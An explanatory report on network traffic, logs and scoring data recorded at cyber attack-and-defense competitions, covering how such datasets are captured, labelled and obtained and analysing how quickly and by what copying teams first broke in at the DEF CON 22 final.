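# Recordings of cyber attack and defense competitions as research data

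## What is recorded when teams attack and defend networks in a competition?

Recordings of cyber attack and defense competitions consist of network traffic, computer logs and scoring data that organizers and researchers save while teams try to break into computers or protect them. DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, has held a formal competition since 1996 (Yam, 2016, *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance*). Universities, companies and armed forces run others. In many of these competitions, called "capture the flag," organizers hide a secret string, the flag, on a machine, and a team proves that it broke in by stealing the string. Researchers use the recordings to study how attackers and defenders work and to test software that detects attacks.

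Researchers are interested in competition recordings mostly because better data are scarce. *PWNJUTSU dataset* (Berady, Jaume and colleagues, 2022) notes that companies that suffer break-ins hold the best evidence of them but seldom release it, for reasons of reputation, privacy and security. To create its data, 22 volunteers attacked copies of a network built to be vulnerable. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) describe the same shortage in *A SoK for SoCs*, for which they needed data to test language models on the work of security analysts. Security firms publish reports on intrusions, but the evidence behind the reports is "almost never released", and the raw data that do circulate aren't labelled to show which events matter. Many researchers therefore make their own data. A survey, *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), found that most of the papers it covered used data collected for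 that one paper, and that most of those datasets were never made public.

A competition avoids much of this. Jones and Conrad (2012), in *"Capture the Flag" Data Capture Experiences*, recorded three events for CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, and the first benefit they list is that the data can be obtained. The traffic is also current, nobody has to anonymize it, and there are usually real people on both sides. Consent is simple to arrange in advance. The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), an American student contest, warns entrants in its *Rules and Requirements* (2025) that organizers may log and release everything that happens on the competition network. A short event also yields a lot of data. *Locked Shields Partners Run 24 (LSPR24)* (2025), from a rehearsal for a large international defense exercise, holds 20 million network conversations from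 31.6 hours of play.

### Two formats

In an attack-defense competition, every team receives the same machine running the same flawed programs, called services. Each team looks for the flaws, repairs its own copies and attacks the other teams' copies. At DEF CON, according to *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), the organizers provide only the compiled program, so teams have to reverse-engineer it to find flaws. In each round, the organizers' game server places a new flag in every service, so a team has to repeat a successful attack to keep scoring. Rounds lasted five minutes at DEF CON 22 in 2014. In the 2026 contest of CyberChallenge.IT, an Italian training program, rounds lasted 120 seconds and each flag stayed valid for five rounds (Kosovo Team 4, 2026).

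Most organizers check that each team's services still work, because switching them off would otherwise be the surest defense. In the usual method, described in ENOWARS's guide *Playing a CTF*, the game server deposits the flag through the service's ordinary functions, as a customer might store a note in an account, and later fetches it with a private token that the other teams lack. A team whose service fails to return the flag loses points. Order of the Overflow's *DC CTF 2021 Finals* (2021) explains that the organizers of that year's DEF CON contest dropped this part of the score. Instead, they tested each repair before putting it into service and rejected any that broke something.

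In a defense competition, teams are not allowed to attack. NCCDC gives each team of up to eight students a network to run, and a red team of professional penetration testers attacks it. A team that attacks anything outside its own network is disqualified. The student teams, called blue teams, earn points by keeping services up and completing business tasks ("injects"), and lose points when the red team gets in. The weights vary by event. NECCDL, for instance, splits the positive score evenly between services and tasks, and deducts up to half of the possible total for red-team successes.

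The competition format strongly affects which questions researchers can answer with the data. When there is a separate red team, hostile traffic comes from known people, and often from addresses that the organizers can list. In an attack-defense competition, one player may attack a rival and then probe her own server five minutes later from the same laptop. Sangster, O'Connor and colleagues warn in *Toward Instrumenting Network Warfare Competitions to Generate Labeled Datasets* that this switching makes it hard to separate attack traffic from defense traffic automatically.

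Because an attack-defense competition sets many teams against identical targets, it is better for comparing attackers, while a defense competition is better for comparing defenders. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* (Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal, 2020) describes a Czech exercise in which five blue teams defended identical networks against one red team. The red team was scheduled to spend the first half hour on reconnaissance, then attempt denial of service, and then attack the web servers. It could depart from this schedule, but when an attack begins in such a recording reflects the organizers' script at least as much as the attackers' speed.

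### Four kinds of record

The largest record is the packet capture, a file holding every packet that passed a point in the network, with its time and content. The captures from DEF CON 22 total 285 gigabytes. A network flow summarizes a whole conversation in one line. In the definition that Yam quotes, a flow covers all traffic with the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, and carries a start time. (A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine.) Logs that a program such as Zeek derives from packets are more detailed than flows but less detailed than the packets themselves, with separate entries for web requests, file transfers and so on. ISI's *NCCDC logs zeek 20170413* (2017) contains such logs from the American student final. Flows and Zeek logs can always be regenerated from packets, but packets can't be recovered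 from either, so Jones and Conrad advise anyone planning a recording to make sure first that the packets are captured.

System and application logs come from the machines themselves. Operating systems record logins, changes of privilege and new accounts, and web servers record the requests they answer. Log entries can far outnumber network records. The Czech exercise produced 469,113 network flows, about 6.1 million Linux log entries and 2.9 million Windows entries over two days.

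Game-state data is the scoring system's record. In an attack-defense competition, the game server produces it. FAUST CTF's *CTF Gameserver*, a package that other organizers can reuse, has a controller that runs the clock and decides which flags to place, and checkers that place the flags, retrieve them and test each team's services. The DEF CON 22 database lists who redeemed which flag in each round, whom they stole it from, when the round began and ended, and which services were down. In a defense competition, the closest equivalent is the officials' tally of uptime, completed tasks and red-team successes. Blue teams in these competitions also write incident reports, with addresses and times, because under the NCCDC rules a thorough report can reduce the penalty for a break-in.

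Suppose two teams, Heron and Otter, run the same small web shop. At 14:03:10, in round 41, a script on a Heron laptop logs in to Otter's shop as an ordinary customer and asks for an invoice, but it sends the path of a file elsewhere on the server instead of an invoice number. The shop should refuse, but because of a programming error it sends back the file, which contains the flag. The connection closes half a second later. At 14:03:40 the script submits the flag to the game server and Heron scores.

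The packet capture contains nearly all of this: the login, the file path where a number should have been, the flag in the reply, and the time of each packet. A researcher can reconstruct the exploit from it, and so can Otter's players if they are watching. The capture does not record the earlier work, so it can't show whether Heron spent six hours or twenty minutes finding the error. It also doesn't show whether a person or an unattended script launched the attack at 14:03:10. Searching the capture for the flag works only if the attacker sends it in readable form. Some teams at DEF CON 22 encoded the flags, so Yam had to search for the encoded versions as well.

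The flow for the same event is one line giving Heron's address and port, the shop's address and port, the protocol, the time (14:03:10), the duration (half a second), and the size (perhaps two kilobytes). Nothing in it marks the event as an attack, and the game server leaves a very similar line when it logs in a minute later to check that the shop works. Flows are useful for counting connections and finding patterns in their timing, such as a burst to every rival at the start of each round, but a single flow rarely shows whether an attack took place.

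On Otter's server, the shop's log may contain the request with the odd file path, if whoever wrote the shop chose to log requests in full. The operating system's log probably contains nothing, since Heron created no account and started no new program. If the exploit had opened a command line on the server, the system log might have recorded a new process, and the shop's log might have shown only an error or a gap. Neither log contains anything about Heron's laptop.

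The game-state entry records that Heron redeemed Otter's shop flag in round 41 and that the shop was up. It is the only record that confirms the string was a genuine flag and earned points. It doesn't show how Heron stole the flag or whether earlier attempts failed, and there would be no entry if Heron had stolen the flag but never submitted it. Under the 2026 CyberChallenge.IT rules, a team could hold a flag for up to ten minutes before submitting it, so the redemption time is only the latest time the theft could have happened.

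The records are therefore most useful together. A researcher can start from a row in the game-state data, search that round's packets for the flag, and read backwards from there to the exploit that fetched it. Yam did much the same for DEF CON 22.

### Where the sensors sit

Capturing traffic means copying it at a chosen point, either with a tap on a cable or by having a switch send duplicates of everything to a recording machine. The recording contains only traffic that crosses that point. Tovarňák and colleagues recorded at a single gateway that all traffic between the red team and the blue teams had to pass through, so they captured the attacks coming in from outside. They missed traffic that stayed inside a blue team's network, such as employees using their own mail server. By the same logic, a recording at the gateway would miss an intruder moving from one compromised machine to the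 next within that network.

Jones and Conrad copied traffic from the central switch at a security conference in 2011 and again in 2012, collecting 375 and 169 gigabytes. They missed most of the hacking contest's traffic because the contest ran on rented cloud servers and most of its traffic didn't pass through the switch. At a student defense competition in 2012, they captured all the red-team and blue-team traffic in only 16 gigabytes, so the size of a recording is a poor guide to what it contains.

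Sangster and colleagues recommend placing one sensor as close as possible to each source of traffic (attackers, defenders, and the people or scripts that play ordinary users) and others at central points where the streams mix. They tried a version of this at the 2009 Cyber Defense Exercise, with one sensor on the red team's link and two around a single blue team. Because of its location, the first sensor recorded mostly the attackers' traffic.

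Even a well-placed sensor can drop packets under load. At DEF CON 22, some traffic between two teams appears in only one team's files. Yam suspects that a recorder was overwhelmed, so he searched both teams' files. The contest also included a radio chat service, which ran on circuit boards that the players carried and sent its messages outside the recorded network.

At ENOWARS, a router rewrites the source address of all game traffic to stop teams from recognizing the game server's checks and blocking everything else. Identifying an attacker therefore requires a capture made on the organizers' side of the router, rather than on the team's own machine. The published files may also differ from what the players had. In 2021, Order of the Overflow gave DEF CON teams anonymized captures during play and described the archived ones as unfiltered. Attackers that year could also keep traffic out of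 the victim's captures by sending it to a special port, but they then earned only half the points for the flag. Studies of how defenders reacted need to account for evidence in the archive that the defenders never had.

Combining records requires clocks that agree. If the clock on Otter's server is forty seconds slow, its log puts Heron's request at 14:02:30, and a researcher who matches records by time may attribute the theft to another team that connected at that moment. The Czech organizers report that they synchronized every machine with a local time server to the microsecond. Even so, their flows and logs list the same computer under different addresses, which researchers have to match. Records that people write by hand have much less precise times. The attackers' log in *PicoDomain* (2020), a small dataset from a simulated company network, is accurate to within a minute, and a busy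 contest server could receive dozens of connections in that time.

Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its addresses, timing or size. Had Otter's shop used an encrypted connection, the file path and the flag would have been unreadable in the capture. Organizers can avoid this problem if they plan for it. *Signals and Symptoms* (2025), a dataset from a simulated railway, includes the key that decrypts the traffic between the attackers' control server and the machines they had taken over. Without a key, the best remaining source is the server's logs, which are stored on machines that the players control. The Czech rules forbade tampering with the logging, but Tovarňák and colleagues acknowledge that entries could have been lost if a blue team made unsanctioned changes, until the support staff noticed.

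### Labels and ground truth

An intrusion detector is software that monitors traffic or logs and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Some detectors compare the data with a list of known attack patterns, and many newer ones learn from examples. To count the attacks a detector misses and the false alarms it raises, a researcher needs packets, flows or log lines with labels that show whether each belongs to an attack, and sometimes which attack. The labels depend on ground truth, an account of what the attackers did that doesn't come from the detector being tested. If the labels were copied from the detector's own alerts, its false alarms would be counted as attacks and the attacks it missed would be counted as harmless activity.

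None of the four records provides complete ground truth. In an attack-defense competition, game-state data comes closest because each redeemed flag proves a theft, but it omits failed attempts and the scouting before an attack. In a defense competition, the easiest method is to label all traffic from the red team's addresses as hostile. The Czech release includes the 28 address ranges that its red team could use. Labels made this way are coarse and known to contain errors, because red teams also send harmless traffic as cover, as the attackers did in 2009. A timetable of attacks is of limited help because red teams improvise.

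Finer labels depend on the attackers writing down what they do. Sangster and colleagues asked for operating systems that would log a red team's tools and commands automatically. In *LSPR23*, Melella (2024) could mark about 1.6 million of some 16 million flows from the Locked Shields exercise as malicious because the red team's actions were well documented. The exercise's 2024 rehearsal produced the LSPR24 recording.

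Even a full transcript of the attackers' commands does not show which alerts each command caused. *DEFENGRAPH* (2026) draws on a five-day exercise in which six professional attackers faced eight defenders. Its data include more than 4,700 records of what the attackers typed and over 6.1 million alerts from the monitoring software, and the two do not match one to one. A single scan can set off hundreds of alerts, while a login with a stolen password may set off none. The defenders' tickets do not settle the matches either, because the defenders wrote them by hand and often combined several alerts into one ticket.

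## Which recordings have been released, and can they still be obtained?

Researchers can still get most of the well-known competition recordings. Several are open downloads, the largest series requires a signed agreement, and at least one older set is no longer on the web. Nobody seems to keep a complete list of these recordings, which are scattered across university pages, software manuals and link collections. In *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets*, Ring, Wunderlich and colleagues (2019) found no overall index of intrusion data either.

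The table covers the main collections. CCDC stands for Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, and sizes are uncompressed unless marked.

| Collection | Format | Records | Size | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON finals (including 2014, 2018, 2021) | Attack-defense | Packets; game-state data for 2014 | 285 GB (2014) | None ready-made | Released publicly |
| Mid-Atlantic CCDC | Defense | Packets | Not stated | Not stated | Public |
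| Western Regional CCDC | Defense | Packets | Not stated | Not stated | Public archive |
| National CCDC finals, 2011–2013 and 2015–2017 | Defense | Packets; Zeek logs for 2017 | 392 GB to 1.99 TB a year | None; red-team subnets for 2011 | On request, with signed agreement |
| Cyber Defense Exercise, 2009 | Defense | Packets, detector alerts, server logs | 15.3 GB | Coarse | No working download |
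| Cyber Defense Exercise, 2016 and 2017 | Defense | Packets, logs, disk images | 130 GB and 37 GB of packets, compressed | Times of compromises | Public domain |
| Cyber Czech, 2019 | Defense | Flows, system logs, network map | 9.5 million records | Red-team address ranges | Public |
| Locked Shields partners' run, 2023 | Defense | Flows | About 16 million flows | On each flow | Public |
| Locked Shields partners' run, 2024 | Defense | Flows, system logs | 20 million flows, over 6 million log entries | On each flow | Public |

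The regional collegiate captures are the least documented. *Public Datasets (PCAPs)*, a page in the manual for the open-source intrusion detector Suricata, links to the Mid-Atlantic captures but gives no years or sizes. The Western competition has its own archive site. Trisul, a maker of network-monitoring software, uses the Western captures in a product tutorial, and its *Sitemap* lists a similar tutorial on the captures from DEF CON 26 (2018). Unlabelled traffic is good enough for practice with a tool, but a researcher who wants to measure something would first have to work out which addresses belonged to whom.

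### The national collegiate finals

The largest series comes from the finals of the National CCDC. The Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security in San Antonio provided the packet captures, and the LANDER project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) hosts them. Each year's set includes a README file.

| Final | Size | Teams | What each team defended |
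|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 392 GB | 9 | Two subnets |
| 2012 | 404 GB compressed | 10 | Machines in the team's room and a cloud network |
| 2013 | 687 GB | 10 | Same arrangement as 2012 |
| 2015 | 1.24 TB | 10 | An office, plus the control center and plant of a small electrical utility |
| 2016 | 1.99 TB | 10 | An office, a remote office and a secure data store |
| 2017 | 1.08 TB | 10 | A comic-book retailer with three remote shops |

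The LANDER project's *NCCDC logs-20120420* (2012) and *NCCDC logs-20130419* (2013) list the same uncompressed size, to the byte, so somebody probably copied the figure from one file to the other by mistake. ISI's online catalogue shows smaller sizes than the READMEs only because it counts in binary units.

No 2014 recording is listed, but ISI may have registered one. The identifiers for the sets from 2011 to 2016 run in sequence, except for a single number missing between 2013 and 2015. The series stops after 2017. The USC/ISI ANT project, which maintains the catalogue, has added other kinds of data as recent as April 2026, but no later collegiate final.

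A researcher can use the READMEs to find any team's main services. In the LANDER project's *NCCDC logs-20170413*, for example, team 4 has the subnet 10.40.40.0 and every team's mail server has an address ending in .10, so team 4's mail server is 10.40.40.10. The LANDER project's *NCCDC logs-20150424* (2015) also identifies a "canary" machine in each team's network, which the staff used to check on the network and the team did not control. Researchers have to exclude its traffic before studying what the team did.

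The attackers are harder to identify. The LANDER project's *NCCDC logs-20110408* lists 25 subnets from which the red team could attack, but none of the later READMEs has such a list. In 2012 and 2013, the scoring software checked the teams' services every three to five minutes, often from a new address chosen at random from a large pool, so an unfamiliar address connecting to a web server could belong to either an attacker or the scoring software.

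The 2011 list is also unsafe to reuse on the 2017 data. It includes the subnet at 10.160.0.1, and some scoring traffic in 2017 came from addresses beginning 10.160.169 and 10.160.201. If the 2011 subnet was large enough to include those addresses, a researcher using the old list could count the organizers' own checks as attacks.

The listed contents are almost entirely packets, with no network diagrams, machine logs, scores or red team notes. The LANDER project's *NCCDC logs-20160422* (2016) states that the files contain exploits and persistent connections from compromised machines but does not identify them. A researcher therefore has the traffic of a national final without knowing which team won or when officials recorded a break-in. In all six READMEs, the section for results obtained with the data reads "No results yet." LANDER last revised these files in 2018 and 2019, so later work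 could be missing, but the lack of reported results is consistent with how much labor the data require.

For 2017, Zeek logs are an easier starting point than the packets. Benjamin Bornholm, a master's student at the Rochester Institute of Technology, generated them from the packets in 2019. ISI distributes the dataset, which is 42 GB compressed and 280 GB uncompressed. It contains the logs in both CSV and JSON, along with the files that Zeek recovered from the traffic, including 73,647 from the first day.

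Bornholm produced the logs by replaying the packets at their original speed into a dummy network interface while Zeek monitored it, and wrote that this preserved the timestamps. The method should preserve the intervals between events, but a program monitoring a live interface normally stamps each packet with its arrival time, so the logs may show when the packets were replayed instead of when they were first captured. Anyone who needs clock times can check by comparing a few log entries with the original packets.

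Researchers must apply to ISI to get any of these sets. According to the USC/ISI ANT project's *ANT dataset requests*, ISI asks for the exact dataset, a description of the project and a few sentences on why the data are needed. At least one e-mail must come from the applicant's institution, and the applicant must sign a use agreement. Commercial use is allowed, and ISI does not ask to review publications before they appear.

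Researchers can also request the data through IMPACT, a data-sharing program backed by the US Department of Homeland Security, but its rules are stricter. The data provider must approve each request for data of this class, and applicants cannot appeal a refusal. Users may keep the data for a renewable 12-month term and must then dispose of them within 30 days. According to ISI, the program supports researchers from only six countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands and Israel. Researchers elsewhere, such as in Germany, would have to apply to ISI directly. ISI describes the IMPACT route as a legacy of earlier government funding, so applying directly is probably safer for everyone.

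These conditions affect whether anyone can check a published result. The READMEs do not allow archiving, so a second researcher can't ask the first for a copy and must get the data from ISI. They also list January 1, 2030 as the end of availability for every year's data. That date may only be a placeholder, but the series depends on one host.

### What West Point lost and what it kept

The Cyber Defense Exercise was an annual contest in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) attacked networks that military academies had built and defended. Recordings from West Point's network exist from at least three years of the contest, but researchers can no longer download the oldest.

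fkie-cad's *CDX CTF 2009*, an entry in a dataset catalogue by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE, describes what the 2009 set contained. Eight teams played for four days. Besides the packets from the three sensors, West Point saved alerts from the intrusion detector Snort and logs from its domain-name server. For the final day there were also web-server logs and the combined records of a central log server. The catalogue's authors looked for the files and found no working link, and they ask anyone who knows of one to tell them. The network diagram disappeared too, when the academy moved its website to a new address.

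At least one copy probably still existed after the website went offline, because the catalogue gives the unpacked size and reproduces sample log lines. Several of those lines are dated November 2011, although the exercise took place in 2009. The catalogue does not mention this discrepancy. Either the clocks were wrong or these logs come from another event, and anyone who recovers a copy should find out which before matching the logs to the packets.

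The recordings from 2016 and 2017 are in much better condition. Petullo, Klimkowski and colleagues (2017) put both into the public domain in *CDX* and offer to mail them on a hard drive for the cost of the drive and shipping. In 2016 they recorded with three sensors: one outside the team's main firewall, one copying traffic from the internal subnets, and one on the subnet of ordinary users. The 2016 capture therefore includes traffic that never left the team's network. The national collegiate captures miss this traffic because the organizers recorded at a central switch between the groups. The 2017 capture also includes internal traffic, but it has gaps because the sensor was not always running.

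The NSA's time-stamped list of compromises is another unusual part of the release. Each entry means either that a monitoring program detected a change to a token, the exercise's version of a flag, or that the red team reported a token to the referees. The 2016 list contains many duplicates and does not explain how the attackers got in, but researchers can use its timestamps to decide where to start looking in the packets. Labels made this way would count as "indirect" in the scheme of Ring and colleagues, because users must build them from additional records.

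The second is a set of disk images from four user machines, taken before and after each exercise so that researchers can see what changed. The images contain live malware. Petullo and colleagues also include network diagrams, about 15.5 million log records for 2016, and that year's rules for the red team.

The main limitation of West Point's data is that they all come from one team, so they can't be used to compare defenders. They do show that team's defense in far more depth than the national collegiate captures do.

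### Inside the Cyber Czech dataset

Cyber Czech 2019, the two-day exercise in Brno, has the most carefully packaged release among the older collections. Tovarňák and colleagues published 469,113 flows and roughly nine million log entries. The data cover seven hours on the first day, when the teams got to know their networks and repaired what they could, and seven and a half hours on the second, including the six-hour contest.

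The flows, Linux logs and Windows logs come in separate archives in JSON, a structured text format, each with a dictionary that explains the fields. Besides the usual one-line summary, the flows include details that the export software read from web, mail and domain-name traffic. The Linux logs include remote logins, new accounts and firewall changes, and the Windows logs include logins, logouts and changes of privilege. The organizers captured full packets during the exercise but released only the flows made from them, so users of the data cannot examine the content of an attack that the export software did not parse.

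The data includes a map of the network, both as a diagram and in a machine-readable format. Without it, a researcher could not easily connect a suspicious flow to the log entries of the machine it reached, because the same computer has different addresses in the flows and the logs. The teams' identical networks used the same internal addresses, so a gateway rewrote them to keep traffic from different teams distinct. A desktop computer with the internal address 10.0.3.32 appears in team 2's flows as 10.2.3.32. In the system logs, it has a third address, on a separate network that the staff used for maintenance. The map has six team networks, but only five teams played, so one network had no defenders.

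The release has no logs from the teams' firewalls, the central gateway or the Android tablets that players could use. Scoring servers measured whether each team's network was working, but the published files don't include the scores. For the attackers, the release includes the planned timetable and the address ranges they could use, but no record of what they did.

### Locked Shields and other releases since 2024

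The clearest example of a public release from an event held since the start of 2024 is the data from the 2024 partners' run of Locked Shields, a rehearsal for the NATO cyber defense center's annual exercise. The data appeared on Zenodo, a public repository, in March 2025. Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) derived them from over 400 GB of captured traffic and describe them in *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* as labelled flows and event logs, with output from Suricata and Zeek, so the release probably doesn't include all the original packets. The flows represent two billion packets and involve about 13,000 addresses, 372 of which Dijk and colleagues link to the red team.

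Each team in Locked Shields defends a much larger network than in the student contests, with more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including industrial control systems and mobile-network equipment. The 2024 network joined government, military and energy sectors, and the release includes a high-level map of it. The organizers had already released a similar set from the 2023 run, and the 2024 version improves the labels for attacks that pass through an already compromised machine. Researchers can develop a method on the 2023 data and test it on the 2024 data.

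Recent releases appear to be rare, though data from 2025 and 2026 events may exist in smaller repositories that are easy to overlook because the field has no index. The national collegiate contest still reserves the right to release its data, but the most recent of its finals in ISI's catalogue is nine years old.

### Consent and privacy

Organizers usually prefer not to anonymize a recording. Anonymized traces lose critical information, as Jones and Conrad said in a 2012 talk, and nobody can match them with other records. For example, if a program scrambles the addresses in the packets but not in the server logs, researchers can no longer match the two.

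Tovarňák and colleagues avoided the problem by making the people in the data fictional. Everyone in the exercise played a role, and the organizers invented all the names and documents. The 20 learners, who came from Czech public administration and critical infrastructure, gave informed consent to the collection and publication of the data. The paper mentions consent only for the learners. The attackers and the people who played ordinary employees came from the national cybersecurity agency and the university's own security team.

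Even when players have invented identities, the recordings can include their real internet activity. The Cyber Czech flows include connections from the teams to the real internet, and the national collegiate captures for 2016 and 2017 include the students' web traffic, which went through a proxy. ISI has not anonymized those captures. If a student checked personal e-mail during the contest, the captures would contain at least the time and the name or address of the site, and more if the connection was unencrypted. This is a good reason for ISI to review requests, even though the review makes the data harder to get.

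A newer dataset in the same catalogue has stronger protection but less detail. In late 2025, researchers recorded real users of SPHERE, a network testbed. The USC/ISI ANT project distributes that recording with scrambled device names and without packet contents or the names of running programs. If organizers released a competition recording this way, nobody could find a stolen flag in the packets or reconstruct the exploit used to steal it.

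Most of these collections cover the competition network and the machines on it, which organizers can monitor as a condition of entry. A player's own laptop may hold private messages, passwords, and tools the player wants to keep from rivals, so recording it would require the player's permission. If the person who wrote a team's exploits refused, the team's record would lose its most informative part. West Point had an easier task because its team recorded a network that it ran itself.

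## How quickly do human teams break in?

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from the DEF CON 22 final of August 2014, in which 20 teams played 272 five-minute rounds over three days. In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Yam combined the recorded packets with the game-state data to work out when each team first stole a flag from each service, and which exploit it used. On the service that was exploited first, the fastest team stole a flag in round 32, after about two hours and 40 minutes, and the median was about round 64, or a little over five hours. However, many teams probably copied their exploits from rivals' traffic, so these times only partly measure how fast people find flaws.

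### From stolen flag to exploit

Yam started from the list of stolen flags in the scoring database. He couldn't search the packets for known attacks, because the organizers had written the services for this contest. Looking for unusual traffic would not have helped either, since most of the traffic was hostile.

The round listed for each flag corresponded to a five-minute window. The organizers had split each team's packets into 306 files of about five minutes each, but the files did not line up with the rounds, so a script picked out every file that overlapped the window.

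The next problem was that the database held only every other character of each 26-character flag. For a flag beginning 1234ABCD, it had 13AC. It also held a hash of each flag, a fingerprint that can be used to check a guess without revealing the original. Yam turned each fragment into a search pattern with a wildcard in every gap, ran it over the right files, and checked each match against the hash.

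The pattern can't match flags that teams encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. But a 26-character flag followed by a line break always becomes 36 characters ending in K, so Yam collected every such string, decoded it and checked the hash again.

A flag in the traffic identifies the connection that carried it from the victim to the attacker. Suppose the flag went from port 8888 on 10.5.1.2, the server of the team Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), to port 58358 on 10.5.2.101, a machine belonging to the team 9447. The exploit should be in the data that 9447's machine sent to PPP's server over the same connection, and another script extracted it.

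This last step fails when the flag leaves by a different route than the exploit used to get in. The team raon_ASRT left a one-line program running on servers it had broken into. The program sent the team the current flag every 60 seconds, so those connections contained no exploit. For blue-lotus's attack on the e-mail service, the script extracted only ordinary commands for listing and printing files, and Yam had to find the break-in by hand. In *Defcon22 Final Traffic Analysis*, the HITCON player Jeffxx describes a two-part attack by PPP, which used a flaw in one service, justify, to plant a link to the flag of another service, wdub, and then fetched the flag through wdub. Someone who worked backwards from the flag would find only the second part.

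Yam found 15,795 of the 17,689 redeemed flags, or 89%, even though the recorder had missed some packets. Packet loss probably doesn't explain most of the other 1,894. Two teams, HITCON and Reckless Abandon, had redeemed 1,367 of them, and random packet loss would not be so concentrated in two teams' thefts. These teams more likely disguised the flags or got them by other means. However, 563 of the missing flags belonged to a single victim, penthackon, which could be due to a recording fault. Yam gives the totals for thieves and victims separately, but a count for each pair of teams would help to distinguish concealment from packet loss.

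The missing packets affect Yam's comparison of exploits but not the first-score times, which come from the database. Yam compared the first successful exploit he could find for each team and service, so if a team's earliest thefts are missing from the traffic, he compared a later exploit.

### First scores on each service

Yam dates a team's working exploit for a service to the round in which the team first redeemed a flag from that service, taken from any opponent. This assumes that teams attack as soon as they can. The five services were a text-based space-trading game (eliza), a web server (wdub), an e-mail server (imap), a program that solves logical constraints (justify) and the radio chat service (badger).

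| Service | First team to score | Round | Median round | Teams that never scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eliza | HITCON | 32 | 64.5 | 1 |
| wdub | HITCON | 54 | 64.5 | 0 |
| imap | HITCON | 93 | 133.5 | 7 |
| justify | PPP | 155 | 222 | 4 |
| badger | Routards | 272 | None | 19 |

Although eliza and wdub have the same median, their times are distributed very differently. On eliza, 19 teams scored at fairly irregular intervals between rounds 32 and 139. On wdub, 17 teams first scored between rounds 54 and 87, eight of them in round 63, and the last three first scored after round 225.

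### Measuring whether two exploits are the same

A copied exploit should resemble the original, but may not match it byte for byte. Yam first tried edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It penalized harmless differences, such as extra blank lines, so he switched to dynamic time warping, a method for comparing recordings that run at different speeds.

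Dynamic time warping lines up two sequences in order, and one element may match several neighboring elements in the other sequence. If the sequences are a and b, the smallest total difference between the first i elements of a and the first j elements of b is

D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}.

The distance between the sequences (5, 5, 9) and (5, 9) is zero, because the single 5 in the second can match both 5s in the first. The edit distance would be one.

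Yam divided each distance by the median exploit length for that service, since longer exploits can differ more by accident. He then sorted the results for all pairs of teams and looked for the first clear gap. On eliza the gap was at 0.02, so he treated any pair below that as the same variant. Imap had no gap because the attack consists of text that changes with every use, so he grouped those exploits by hand according to the order of their mail commands.

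| Service | Teams with PPP's variant, including PPP | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| eliza | 15 | HITCON, Reckless Abandon, KAIST GoN and Men in Black Hats |
| wdub | 16 | binja and Gallopsled; shellphish and penthackon |
| justify | 10 | raon_ASRT and Routards; StratumAuhuur and binja; Gallopsled and 9447 |
| imap | 9 | raon_ASRT, shellphish, 9447 and penthackon |

The groups without PPP are less certain because, for the final grouping, Yam compared each exploit only with PPP's. Two exploits at the same distance from PPP's may not be close to each other, just as two towns 50 km from Paris may be 100 km apart. The measure also treats bytes as numbers, so the letter A is 1 away from B and 57 away from z, but these distances have nothing to do with what an exploit does.

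Yam's grouping can also miss copies. According to Stratum 0's *DEF CON 22 Capture The Flag* (2014), an account by a StratumAuhuur player, the team replicated PPP's attack on justify, but the grouping puts the two teams' first exploits in different variants. Either StratumAuhuur had heavily rewritten the attack, or it first scored with a different exploit.

Similarity also doesn't show who copied whom. Yam infers that PPP was the likely source of the eliza exploit that 15 teams shared, but his own timing table shows that four of those teams scored before PPP, which first scored in round 51. The earliest was raon_ASRT, in round 36, so it is the better candidate if the exploit had a single source.

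### Why did eight teams first score in round 63?

HITCON first scored on wdub in round 54 and PPP in round 60. Then eight teams first scored in round 63: StratumAuhuur, CodeRed, 9447, Reckless Abandon, More Smoked Leet Chicken, BalalaikaCr3w, w3stormz and HackingForChiMac. This is very unlikely to be chance, since thirteen teams first scored between rounds 61 and 70, an average of only 1.3 per round.

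The best explanation is that the eight teams copied PPP. According to the instructions that Jeffxx reproduces, the organizers gave each team a capture of its own traffic every 15 minutes, or three rounds, so a capture containing PPP's first attacks could have reached the victims just in time for round 63. The exploit was also very easy to reuse. It was a directory traversal, a request for a file outside the folder that the server is meant to share, like Heron's attack on Otter's shop. A team that found the request in its traffic only had to send it to everyone else. Jeffxx labels it "easy replay" and lists quick reuse of other teams' wdub and imap exploits among the keys to winning. All eight teams' exploits are in the same group as PPP's.

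HITCON had the same variant six rounds before PPP, and Yam thinks HITCON was the source because it was first. If so, it's odd that nobody followed in round 57. HITCON's attacks were probably harder to spot than PPP's. Teams looked for break-ins by searching their outgoing traffic for their own flags, and Yam found 99% of the flags PPP stole in readable or Base64 form, but only 51% of HITCON's. These figures cover all services, so HITCON may have been less careful on wdub, but they still make PPP the more likely source.

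Several other explanations are possible:

- **Independent discovery.** A directory traversal is a simple attack with few ways to write it, so teams that found the flaw on their own would have sent similar requests. This could explain why the exploits are alike, but not why eight teams used them within the same five minutes.
- **A change to the service.** Stratum 0 mentions that wdub later gained its own scripting language, and an update could have opened a new flaw to everyone at once. However, the eight exploits match the ones that HITCON and PPP had already used.
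- **A scoring fault.** Legitimate Business Syndicate's *Final Scores* (2014), by the contest's organizers, describes a bug that they fixed on the first afternoon. If play ran without a break from 10 a.m., round 63 began at about 3:10 that afternoon. But the bug affected how the system shared out points at the end of a round, so it should not have changed when thefts were recorded.
- **Trading.** Yam found unexplained encrypted traffic, apparently from file-sharing software, between machines of HackingForChiMac and More Smoked Leet Chicken, both of which are among the eight. Two teams that cooperated would still leave six to explain.

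Anyone with the game-state data could test the copying explanation by checking whether PPP had stolen a wdub flag from each of the eight teams before round 63. A team that had lost no flag would have had no successful attack to copy.

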